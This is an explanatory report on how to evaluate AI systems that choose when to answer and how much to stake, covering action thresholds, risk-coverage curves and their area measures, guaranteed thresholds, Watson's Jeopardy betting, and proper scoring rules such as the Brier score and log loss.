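# Evaluating AI systems that choose when to act and how much to stake

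## What changes when an AI system chooses when to act and how much to stake?

Most tests of artificial intelligence (AI) give a system a fixed list of questions and score it by the share it answers correctly. Many AI systems now have some choice over when to act, and some also choose how much to stake. A language model, a system trained to produce text, may reply that it does not know. An agent, which takes actions in several steps such as running code or querying a database, may stop before it does something it cannot undo. A trading or forecasting agent chooses its bets and their sizes. Engineers, statisticians and gamblers worked on versions of this problem long before language models existed. They developed three main ways to measure such a decision-maker: curves that plot its error rate against the share of cases it attempts, scoring rules for the probabilities it states, and the growth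 rate of its wealth when it bets.

### Three decisions and the words for them

An agent of this kind decides what to answer, whether to give that answer, and how much to stake on it. In an ordinary test, the agent chooses only its answers, because it must attempt every question and every question counts the same.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, represent a system that may decline to answer as a pair of functions. The classifier maps each input to an answer, and a separate selection function gives the probability that the system releases that answer. The separation matters because a system can have a good classifier and a poor selection function, or the reverse. In their model, the system cannot choose how much to stake on an answer.

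To abstain is to decline to answer, act or bet on an item that was on offer. Coverage is the share of offered items on which the agent acts, and selective risk is the error rate on those items. A system that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 6 of the 60 wrong has a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.1. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents know when to stop, counts refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action as abstaining. Stopping in time is harder for an agent than for a system that only answers questions, because the reason to stop may appear partway through the task and many actions, unlike a wrong answer, cannot be fixed by a later correction.

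Confidence is the agent's probability that its answer is right, either stated or implied by its behaviour. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain calibration with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which it should rain on about 30% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. An agent can have either property without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

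The remaining terms come from betting. A stake is the amount committed to one decision, usually given as a fraction of the bankroll, the total wealth from which the agent draws its stakes. Odds determine how much a winning stake earns. For example, someone who buys a contract for 80 cents that pays $1 if some event happens is risking 80 cents to win 20. The odds are 1 to 4, and the price implies a probability of 0.8. The buyer's edge is the true probability minus the probability implied by the price, so if the true probability is 0.9, the edge is 0.1.

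### Accuracy, win rate and profit

Accuracy is misleading when an agent may abstain, because it counts an abstention the same as an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. Of the questions they attempted, the newer model got about 46% right and the older one about 24%.

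Kalai and colleagues prove that if a right answer earns 1 and both an error and an abstention earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Scoring an agent only on the questions it attempts, as gamblers do when they quote a win rate, lets it improve its score by attempting less. An agent that answers only the easiest of 100 questions, and gets it right, has a perfect record. Win rate also leaves out the price of each bet. Suppose one agent buys contracts for 95 cents each, and 90% of them pay $1. It loses an average of 5 cents per contract despite winning 90% of its bets. Another agent buys contracts for 10 cents each, and 20% of them pay $1. On average, it doubles its money.

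Total profit accounts for prices, but it mixes the quality of the agent's judgement with the size of its bets. An agent that stakes $100 where another stakes $1 on the same outcomes will make a hundred times the profit or loss, even if it knows no more. Even when every stake is the same, profit can rise for reasons that are easy to misread. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models sequences of nine contracts for programming tasks. Success on an accepted contract paid $1, failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one, so accepting everything and declining everything both had an expected profit of zero, while perfect foresight would have earned an average of 50 cents a contract.

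Some models, notably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, earned far more on the ninth contract than on the first, mostly because they had come to accept fewer contracts. Their ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones had improved only slightly. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of its contracts by the fifth, but it had not become any better at telling which tasks were feasible. It had some of that ability from the start, and declining more often let it use it. Someone looking only at profits could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned something new about its own skills.

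### The action threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points (the error penalty) and an abstention earns 0. An agent whose answer is right with probability *p* can expect to earn, by answering,

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), the action threshold. At the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected score, and the usual convention is to answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 4 gives 0.8 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty, as in plain accuracy scoring, the threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. The test's instructions would state a confidence target *t*, and the scoring would deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, so a target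 of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3.

The threshold also acts as the price of a bet. Answering under a penalty of 4 means risking 4 points to win 1, the same odds as paying 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. A test with an error penalty is in effect a series of bets with fixed odds and a fixed stake, and the system can choose only whether to take each one.

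In 1957, C. K. Chow wrote about classification with a "reject option", which lets a machine decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. In Chow's model, as Franc and colleagues restate it, a wrong answer and a rejection each carry a penalty. The best strategy is to give the answer with the lowest expected penalty, or to reject if that exceeds the penalty for rejecting. The points scheme above is the same model with the zero point shifted. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*, so the agent should abstain when its chance of error is above 1/(1 + *L*).

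Some designers can't say in numbers how bad an error is. A hospital may find it easier to require that at most 2% of the released answers be wrong, or that the system handle at least 80% of cases. Franc and colleagues prove that such requirements lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system releases an answer if its expected loss is below a cut-off and withholds it if the loss is above. Cases exactly at the cut-off may have to be decided partly at random.

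*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to agents that answer questions from a database of intensive-care records. The rule's derivation assumes, among other things, that an abstention scores exactly zero. In the paper's test, however, some questions have no answer in the database, and refusing one of those earns a full point. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is *ε*, the threshold for answering rises to (*L* + *ε*)/(1 + *L*). Only about 3% of the questions were unanswerable, so the correction was small. A system that refuses every question scores 0.03 per question whatever the penalty, which gives a useful baseline. An unaided agent that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 46% of its answers wrong and scored −3.02 at a penalty of 9, far below that baseline.

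The formula also assumes that *p* is the real chance of being right. The abstract of *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of pattern recognition, reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. A more basic worry is that language models may not apply any threshold at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly abstained more often as the penalty in their instructions rose.

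The threshold also does not determine when an agent should give up on a task it has begun. Song and colleagues can apply Chow's rule to a finished answer, but they found no such formula for stopping midway, so they had to set that cut-off by trial on past cases. Acting on an early estimate may end a run that would have succeeded, and their score gives no credit for the computation saved.

### Three agents with the same answers

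A small example shows how much an agent's results can depend on its stated confidence alone. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, with a true success rate of 0.9, and 50 are hard, with a true success rate of 0.5. Three agents, A, B and C, would give identical answers to every task, and on average 45 + 25 = 70 of those answers are right. The agents differ only in the confidence they state.

| Agent | Stated confidence, easy tasks | Stated confidence, hard tasks | Calibration | Discrimination |
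|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | Exact | Yes |
| B | 0.99 | 0.9 | Overconfident | Yes, the same ranking as A |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | Exact on average | None |

With an error penalty of 4, the action threshold is 0.8. Each agent acts when its own stated confidence is above that threshold. A attempts the easy tasks and skips the hard ones. It gets 45 right and 5 wrong, so it scores 45 − 20 = 25 points, or 0.25 per task offered. B's confidence is above the threshold on every task, so it attempts them all. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong and scores 70 − 120 = −50 points, or −0.5 per task offered. C's confidence is below the threshold on every task, so it abstains from all of them and scores 0.

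B's loss comes entirely from the hard tasks. Its confidence of 0.9 implies an expected gain of half a point on each, but each attempt actually loses 1.5 points on average. C can't tell the hard tasks from the easy ones, on which it would have gained half a point each on average. Given that limit, C makes no mistake, because attempting a task with a 0.7 chance of success loses half a point on average.

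Accuracy, measured as the share of all 100 tasks answered correctly, is 70% for B, 45% for A and 0% for C, so it ranks the agent with the worst result first. The gaps between the three agents also depend on the penalty.

| Error penalty | Action threshold | A, points per task | B, points per task | C, points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
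| 2 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

At a penalty of 0 or 1, all three systems have the same average score, so a test with either setting could not detect that A's confidence estimates are better than the others'. (At a penalty of 1, A is exactly at the threshold for hard tasks, so it earns nothing from them on average whether or not it attempts them.) At a penalty of 2, B and C tie, although their faults are different. B's is easier to fix. Someone with a record of B's past results could replace its 0.99 with 0.9 and its 0.9 with 0.5, and B would then behave exactly like A. Song and colleagues make a similar correction to their confidence estimates before applying the threshold. Relabelling can't help C, because C gives every task the same number.

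Trained models can have nearly the same fault as C. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) taught small language models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems itself, and it could solve 81.8%. Its choices matched its overall ability almost exactly, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had kept every problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each right decision, raised this to 87.8%.

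### Watson's buzzer and Watson's bets

Agents A, B and C never choose a stake. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, is an early and well-documented example of a machine that did. In February 2011 it won a televised match of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* with 77,147 points, against 24,000 for Ken Jennings and 21,600 for Brad Rutter, arguably the two best human players in the show's history. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how Watson decided when to press the buzzer and how much to bet.

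On an ordinary clue, the first player to buzz may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so the error penalty is 1. By default, Watson buzzed when its confidence in its best answer was above roughly 50%, which matches the formula.

The formula treats silence as worth zero, but in a contest, staying silent lets an opponent answer. For an average human player early in a game, the IBM team estimated that a right answer to a $1,000 clue raises the chance of winning the game by about 3.25 percentage points, while leaving the clue to the opponents lowers it by a little under 1 point. Accounting for that loss reduces the threshold for answering to about 0.44. After an opponent has answered wrongly, the threshold rises to about 0.67, because contestants tend to have the same gaps in knowledge, so a rival's error is a reason to doubt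 one's own answer.

Near the end of a game, the threshold could move much further. In one set of simulated positions, one $2,000 clue remained before the final round and Watson's opponents had $13,000 and $6,600. Watson's best threshold was 0.12 if its own score was just below $13,000 and 0.65 if it was just above. In a practice game, the threshold fell to zero because Watson was so far ahead that a right answer would secure the win and a wrong one would leave it no worse off than not answering.

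The bets needed a separate calculation. Three clues in each game are "Daily Doubles", which only the player who selects them may answer, for a stake the player names. Watson first estimated its chance of answering correctly, *p*, from how it had done on earlier clues in the category. For every stake it then computed

*p* × (chance of winning the game after gaining the stake) + (1 − *p*) × (chance of winning after losing it),

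with the chances of winning supplied by a neural network trained on millions of simulated games.

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each. Its best bet on a Daily Double was the $5 minimum at 45% confidence, about $9,300 at 75%, and the full $11,000 at 85%. Watson's confidence was 75%, but it bet $6,700 because the team had added limits on risk to guard against errors in its estimates. The team estimated that this caution lowered Watson's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. The betting method as a whole made a much larger difference. In simulations, Watson won 61% of games with the team's earlier rules of thumb, which ignored confidence, 64% when the new method assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double, and 67% when it used Watson's live estimates.

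A player who wanted the most dollars on average would have bet differently. A Daily Double pays even money, so at any confidence above 50% each extra dollar staked raises the expected score, and the best bet is the whole score. But an agent that keeps staking its whole bankroll will eventually lose it. At 75% confidence, it has about a 6% chance of surviving ten rounds. To make the bankroll grow as fast as possible over many bets, the agent should stake only a fraction of it, known as the Kelly stake. Watson's aim was to win the game, or in the televised match to maximise its chance of finishing first plus half its chance of finishing second. Whether $6,700 was too much or too little depends on the aim.

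The same goes for whether to answer correctly. Peter Gordon, a puzzle editor, sent the team a position in which the last clue before the final round is a Daily Double, Watson has $6,000, and its opponents have $10,000 and −$1,000. Gordon advised betting $1,000 and answering wrong on purpose. Watson would drop to $5,000, exactly half the leader's score. The leader could then guarantee at least a tie by betting nothing in the final round, and would be likely to do so. In that case, Watson could share first place by betting everything in the final round and answering correctly. Overtaking the leader with a large bet on the Daily Double would have required Watson to answer both that clue and the final one correctly.

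## What does a risk-coverage curve show, and what does it miss?

A tester had to choose an error penalty to score agents A, B and C, and that choice determined whether the agents tied or finished far apart. A risk-coverage curve avoids the choice by showing an agent's selective risk at every level of coverage. Users who can tolerate different error rates can use the same plot to find the coverage the agent achieves at their rate.

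### Building the curve

The tester makes the agent answer every item, including those it would otherwise skip, and records a confidence for each answer. The tester then sorts the answers from most to least confident and sets the threshold so that only the first one passes. After recording the coverage and selective risk, the tester lowers the threshold to let in one more answer, and repeats this until every answer passes. The curve plots selective risk against coverage. Its right-hand end is the agent's ordinary error rate, because at full coverage the agent answers everything.

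Agent A is most confident on its 50 easy tasks, where its error rate is 0.1, so its expected curve is flat at 0.1 up to a coverage of 0.5. Above that coverage it also answers hard tasks, half of which it gets wrong, and the selective risk at coverage *c* is 0.5 − 0.2/*c*. That is 0.17 at a coverage of 0.6, 0.25 at 0.8 and 0.30 at 1. Agent B ranks the tasks in the same order, so it has the same curve. Agent C gives every task a confidence of 0.7, so the tasks can't be ranked by confidence. If the tasks it answers are picked at random, its expected curve is flat at 0.3.

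### The area under the curve

To compare agents by a single number, researchers average the selective risk over all coverage levels. The result is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. For *N* answers sorted by confidence,

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*,

where *R*ᵢ is the error rate among the *i* most confident answers. Franc and colleagues point out what this average means in practice: it is the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

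The AURC is about 0.161 for A and B, and 0.30 for C. For A and B, the flat half of the curve contributes 0.05 and the rising half contributes 0.25 − 0.2 ln 2, or about 0.111.

Even a perfect ranking, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one, has some area under its curve, because full coverage includes the wrong answers. If the overall error rate is *e*, that area is *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*), which is 0.050 for an error rate of 0.3. The excess AURC (E-AURC) subtracts this area, leaving 0.111 for A and B and 0.250 for C. A cannot reach an excess of zero, even with the true success rate of every task, because a perfect ranking also requires knowing which five of the 50 easy answers will be wrong.

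### Why B's overconfidence disappears

Neither number separates A from B, although at a penalty of 4 A gained 25 points and B lost 50. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, and B's 0.99 and 0.9 sort the tasks the same way as A's 0.9 and 0.5. The agents differ in where they choose to stop on the curve. At that penalty, A stops at a coverage of 0.5 with a selective risk of 0.1, while B attempts every task and has a selective risk of 0.3. The curve therefore measures how well an agent could do if someone else set its threshold.

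Training can improve the order of a model's confidences and their calibration separately. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on multi-step factual questions with two different rewards. One combined correctness with calibrated confidence, and the other, derived from AURC, encouraged ranking right answers above wrong ones. The calibration-trained version had a much smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.05 against 0.24) but a worse AURC (0.51 against 0.44). On the tenth of questions where each version was most confident, the calibration-trained version got 53.5% right and the ranking-trained version got 66.0%. In a separate test on medical questions, they applied temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that rescales all confidences by one rule. The selective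 results did not change, because the rescaling kept the confidences in the same order.

The curve also treats all errors as equally serious, a simplification that UtilityBench, discussed later, drops. It assumes that every agent faces the same items, which isn't true when agents can seek out easy questions.

### When one confident error outweighs many doubtful ones

The most confident answer counts towards all *N* error rates in the AURC formula, while the least confident counts only towards the last. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) showed that an error in a large sample has weight −ln(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit. In a test with 100 answers, an error on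 the most confident answer adds 0.052 to the AURC, the same amount as errors on all 30 of the least confident answers combined.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that these weights make AURC unreliable for comparing methods. They say a measure should improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays fixed. They measure ranking with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the invented example below, two systems each give 20 answers, and AURC moves the wrong way by that standard.

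| System | Positions of the wrong answers, most confident first | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Q | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.106 | 0.081 |

P is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, but its AURC is almost twice as high because its most confident answer is wrong.

The last column is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Its vertical axis shows the wrong answers released as a share of all items offered, where the ordinary curve shows them as a share of the items answered. An error's weight then rises only in proportion to its rank, so an error on the most confident answer counts about twice as much as one in the middle. The area follows from accuracy (*acc*) and AUROC:

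AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *acc* × (1 − *acc*) + ½(1 − *acc*)².

AUGRC lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better. It equals half the probability that, of two randomly drawn answers, both are wrong or the only wrong one has the higher confidence. A and B each have an accuracy of 0.7 and an AUROC of 0.738, so their AUGRC is 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10. C has the same accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5, so its AUGRC is 0.045 + 0.105 = 0.15.

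| Agent | Accuracy at full coverage | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.161 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.161 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.15 |

Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image-classification datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which methods were in the top three on five of the six. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that chance variation in the test data did not explain the changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had a better AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and better ranking. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but four high-confidence ones produced the first four peaks in its curve. The pictures behind the confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so part of the method's AURC penalty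 came from faults in the test.

The case against AURC is weaker when confident errors are real. System Q makes no mistakes in its first 11 answers, so it is the better choice for anyone content with 55% coverage, and it also has the better AURC. P has the lower selective risk only above 60% coverage. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that confident errors limited how safely some language models could operate. One of their confidence measures, semantic entropy, is based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. For a small Qwen model, many right answers and many wrong ones had an entropy near zero, so no entropy threshold could separate them. On biomedical questions, entropy-based measures could not bring the error rate of another model, Ministral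 8B, down to 15% at any useful coverage. A good AUROC can hide such a floor, which a user with a strict error limit needs to know about. When the intended coverage is known, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than either area.

### Small samples, ties and cut-offs

The left end of the curve is computed from very few answers. If A took many fresh 100-task tests, its measured AURC would vary around 0.16 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so values from 0.08 to 0.25 would be normal. About nine-tenths of that variance comes from the easy tasks, where A makes only five errors on average. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate of AURC is in general biased in finite samples, though it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

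*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated an earlier test of whether a model's reasoning is more reliable when its uncertainty about the final answer falls at every step. For one model, uncertainty fell at every step on only 3 of 500 mathematics problems. The estimated difference in accuracy between those 3 problems and the rest was therefore very imprecise, at 10 percentage points with a 95% interval from −26 to +78.

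Tied confidence scores caused a different problem in Cochran's first analysis, which was meant to compare two filters at the same coverage, 0.593. A threshold accepts either all the answers with the same score or none of them, and so many answers were tied that one filter's coverage was 0.873. The comparison showed no clear benefit from that filter on any model. Cochran then accepted exactly the intended number of answers, breaking ties at random and averaging over 100 draws. With this change, the filter reduced false positives on the study's main model by 1.4 percentage points on one set of problems and 15.5 on another, and both intervals excluded zero.

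Tied confidences can make AURC badly misleading. Agent C gives every answer the same confidence, so software that leaves tied answers in their original order will rank them in the order of the test file. If the file happens to list the easy tasks first, C will get an AURC of 0.161, the same as A.

Some studies compute the area over only part of the curve. Cochran compared the falling-uncertainty signal, a yes-or-no flag, with the model's uncertainty at the last step, which can take several values. Over the full curve, the last-step measure had the better area in seven of eight combinations of model and problem set. When Cochran cut the area off at 73.7% coverage, a level the original study used, it was better in six. The original study did not report which range it used for its areas. A yes-or-no flag is at a disadvantage in such comparisons because it can't rank the answers within the flagged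 group or the unflagged group.

Differences in overall accuracy are harder to correct for. AURC mixes accuracy with ranking, and E-AURC, which researchers introduced to isolate the ranking, still depends on accuracy. An agent that ranks its answers at random and has an error rate of 0.1 gets an E-AURC of 0.095, which is better than A's 0.111, even though only A can tell easy tasks from hard ones. AUGRC separates the two more cleanly. Subtracting ½(1 − *acc*)² from it and dividing the result by *acc* × (1 − *acc*) leaves 1 − AUROC, which is 0.26 for A and 0.5 for the random ranker.

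### Agents that only answer or refuse

Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know" on its own. If such a model gives no confidence scores, it has only one coverage and one selective risk, which make a single point on the plot. The two OpenAI models in the SimpleQA comparison each give one such point, the newer at a coverage of 0.48 and the older at 0.99. We can't tell from their error rates which model is better at choosing what to skip, because the older one might also have a much lower error rate if it answered only the 48% of questions it was most confident about.

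Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, handle this by comparing systems at matched coverage. They set a confidence threshold on a model that answers everything, so that it releases the same share of answers as the abstaining model, and compare the two error rates. One test used TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. After this training, a Qwen model answered 72.7% of a set of trivia questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. Before training, the same model got 22.1% wrong when limited to the 72.7% of answers it was most confident in.

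The trained model might have gained by answering better or by choosing better what to withhold. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues write the selective risk at coverage *c* as

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*(answering) − *G*(withholding) × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*(answering) is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*(withholding) is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For agent A at a coverage of 0.5, the answers don't change and the original model would have got half of the withheld hard tasks wrong, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.1.

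Across nine combinations of model and question set, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL models declined to answer. The figure was about the same, at 84.6%, when the original models declined questions using a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's lower error rate therefore came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained models for accuracy alone and afterwards added a threshold on confidence, which a small classifier estimated from the model's internal activity. At the same coverage, these models averaged 26.0% errors, against 26.9% for TruthRL.

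A threshold also lets the user change coverage later. Retraining TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can only lower its coverage further, so it produces only the left-hand part of the curve.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Someone who wants at most 2% errors could read the matching threshold off a measured curve, but the measured error rate might be low by luck. Luo and colleagues used 1,272 medical questions to set thresholds for 75% accuracy. At its threshold, their calibration-trained model was 81.0% accurate on those questions but only 72.2% accurate on new ones. It had answered only 1.7% of the original questions, about 21.

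Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a method for choosing a threshold while allowing for luck in the sample. It uses a set of labelled examples that were not used in training. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the answers that pass and the errors among them. It then finds the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would occur with only a small probability *δ*. That rate is an upper bound on the true selective risk, and it holds with probability 1 − *δ*. The method lowers the threshold if the bound is below the target and raises it otherwise. Because each threshold tried is another chance for a bound to be wrong, the method divides *δ* among the attempts.

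The upper bound on the error rate can be far above the observed rate. If 50 answers pass the threshold and 5 are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but the bound at 95% confidence is about 20%. With 50 errors in 500 answers, the bound is about 12.5%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 2% at 99.9% confidence takes 342 answers, even if none are wrong.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a neural network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it answered every time. They used roughly 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. For a target error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence, the network answered on 84.7% of the second set, and 1.5% of its answers were wrong. For a target of 1%, it answered on 78.6%, and 0.9% of its answers were wrong.

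The guarantee does not require calibrated confidence. Given enough of B's past results and a target risk of 15%, the method would set the threshold between 0.9 and 0.99 and release only the easy tasks. It would do the same for A with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. But a poor ranking reduces coverage. C has no threshold with a selective risk below 30%, so it would have to abstain from every task to meet the same target.

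Small changes in the procedure can invalidate the guarantee. Lowering the threshold does not always raise selective risk, because each newly accepted correct answer reduces it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method, which accepts as many answers as its calibration data appear to allow, exceeds its risk target. One remedy is to fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance and divide *δ* among them, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does for a system that checks mathematical answers with formal proofs. Its guarantee covers the whole system as calibrated, including how it generates and normalises answers, so changing any part requires recalibration.

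Published guarantees also differ in what they limit. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compares nine kinds of bound. With wrong answers limited to 10% of all requests, it reports a guaranteed coverage of 94.0% on one set of requests to digital assistants, against 73.8% with a cruder bound. AUGRC averages the same quantity, wrong answers as a share of all requests. At 50% coverage, this limit would allow 20% of the released answers to be wrong.

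### When the tasks change

All these guarantees assume that future tasks come from the same source as the calibration examples, and they tend to work well when that is true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that across 500 trials on each of its datasets, a threshold set on 30% of the prompts kept the error rate on new prompts close to the target.

Suppose instead that the mix of tasks changes. If agent A's target error rate is 30%, a threshold that releases everything meets it on average when half the tasks are hard. If the share of hard tasks rises to 80%, A's error rate rises to 42%. A threshold that releases only the easy tasks would keep the selective risk at 10%, but coverage would fall from 50% to 20%. A change in the mix can therefore raise selective risk most when the threshold releases tasks of very different difficulty.

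In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of question groups, a single threshold, set by a standard method meant to guarantee a risk limit, exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty. On one set of science questions, two of their three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On a harder set, one of those two models abstained from every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly.

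Moving a model to a different kind of task can also change what its confidence score means. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports 27 tests in which a small language model moved to new tasks with a threshold meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%. When the threshold applied to the probability of the model's top answer, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 tests and averaged 16.0%. A likely reason is that the tasks offered different numbers of answer options, and a top probability of 0.6 means something different with two options than with ten. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 tests and averaged 6.4%.

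## How do scoring rules reward honest confidence, and what do they do with abstention?

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of an agent's confidences, so A and B have the same curve even though B overstates its chances on every task. A scoring rule uses the confidence values themselves, taking one stated probability and one outcome and returning a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) recounts that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s saw such scores as a reward system for getting human experts to state their judgements as probabilities.

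### The Brier score and log loss

Suppose an agent gives an answer with confidence *s*, and let *Z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between the two:

Brier score = (*s* − *Z*)².

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened:

log loss = −ln *s* if the answer is right, and −ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong.

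For both, lower is better, and a tester averages over all the answers. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "right" and "wrong", which doubles the Brier score, or reverse the signs so that higher is better.)

A few lines of algebra show that honesty is optimal under the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)².

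The term *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't depend on the agent's stated confidence. The term (*s* − *p*)² is zero when the agent states *p* and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected penalty only by stating *p*. That term is the average penalty a misstatement adds. B states 0.9 on hard tasks that it has an even chance of getting right, which adds an average of 0.4², or 0.16, to its penalty per task.

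Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose a test scores an agent by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An agent with a 0.9 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.82 if it reports 0.9 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.90 if it claims to be certain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use this linear score as an example of an appealing but improper rule.

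The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they treat confident errors. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.9999, the Brier score rises only slightly, to just under 1, but the log loss doubles to 9.2. At a confidence of 1, a wrong answer has an infinite log loss, so testers usually cap the confidence just below 1. In betting, log loss also determines how fast a bankroll grows.

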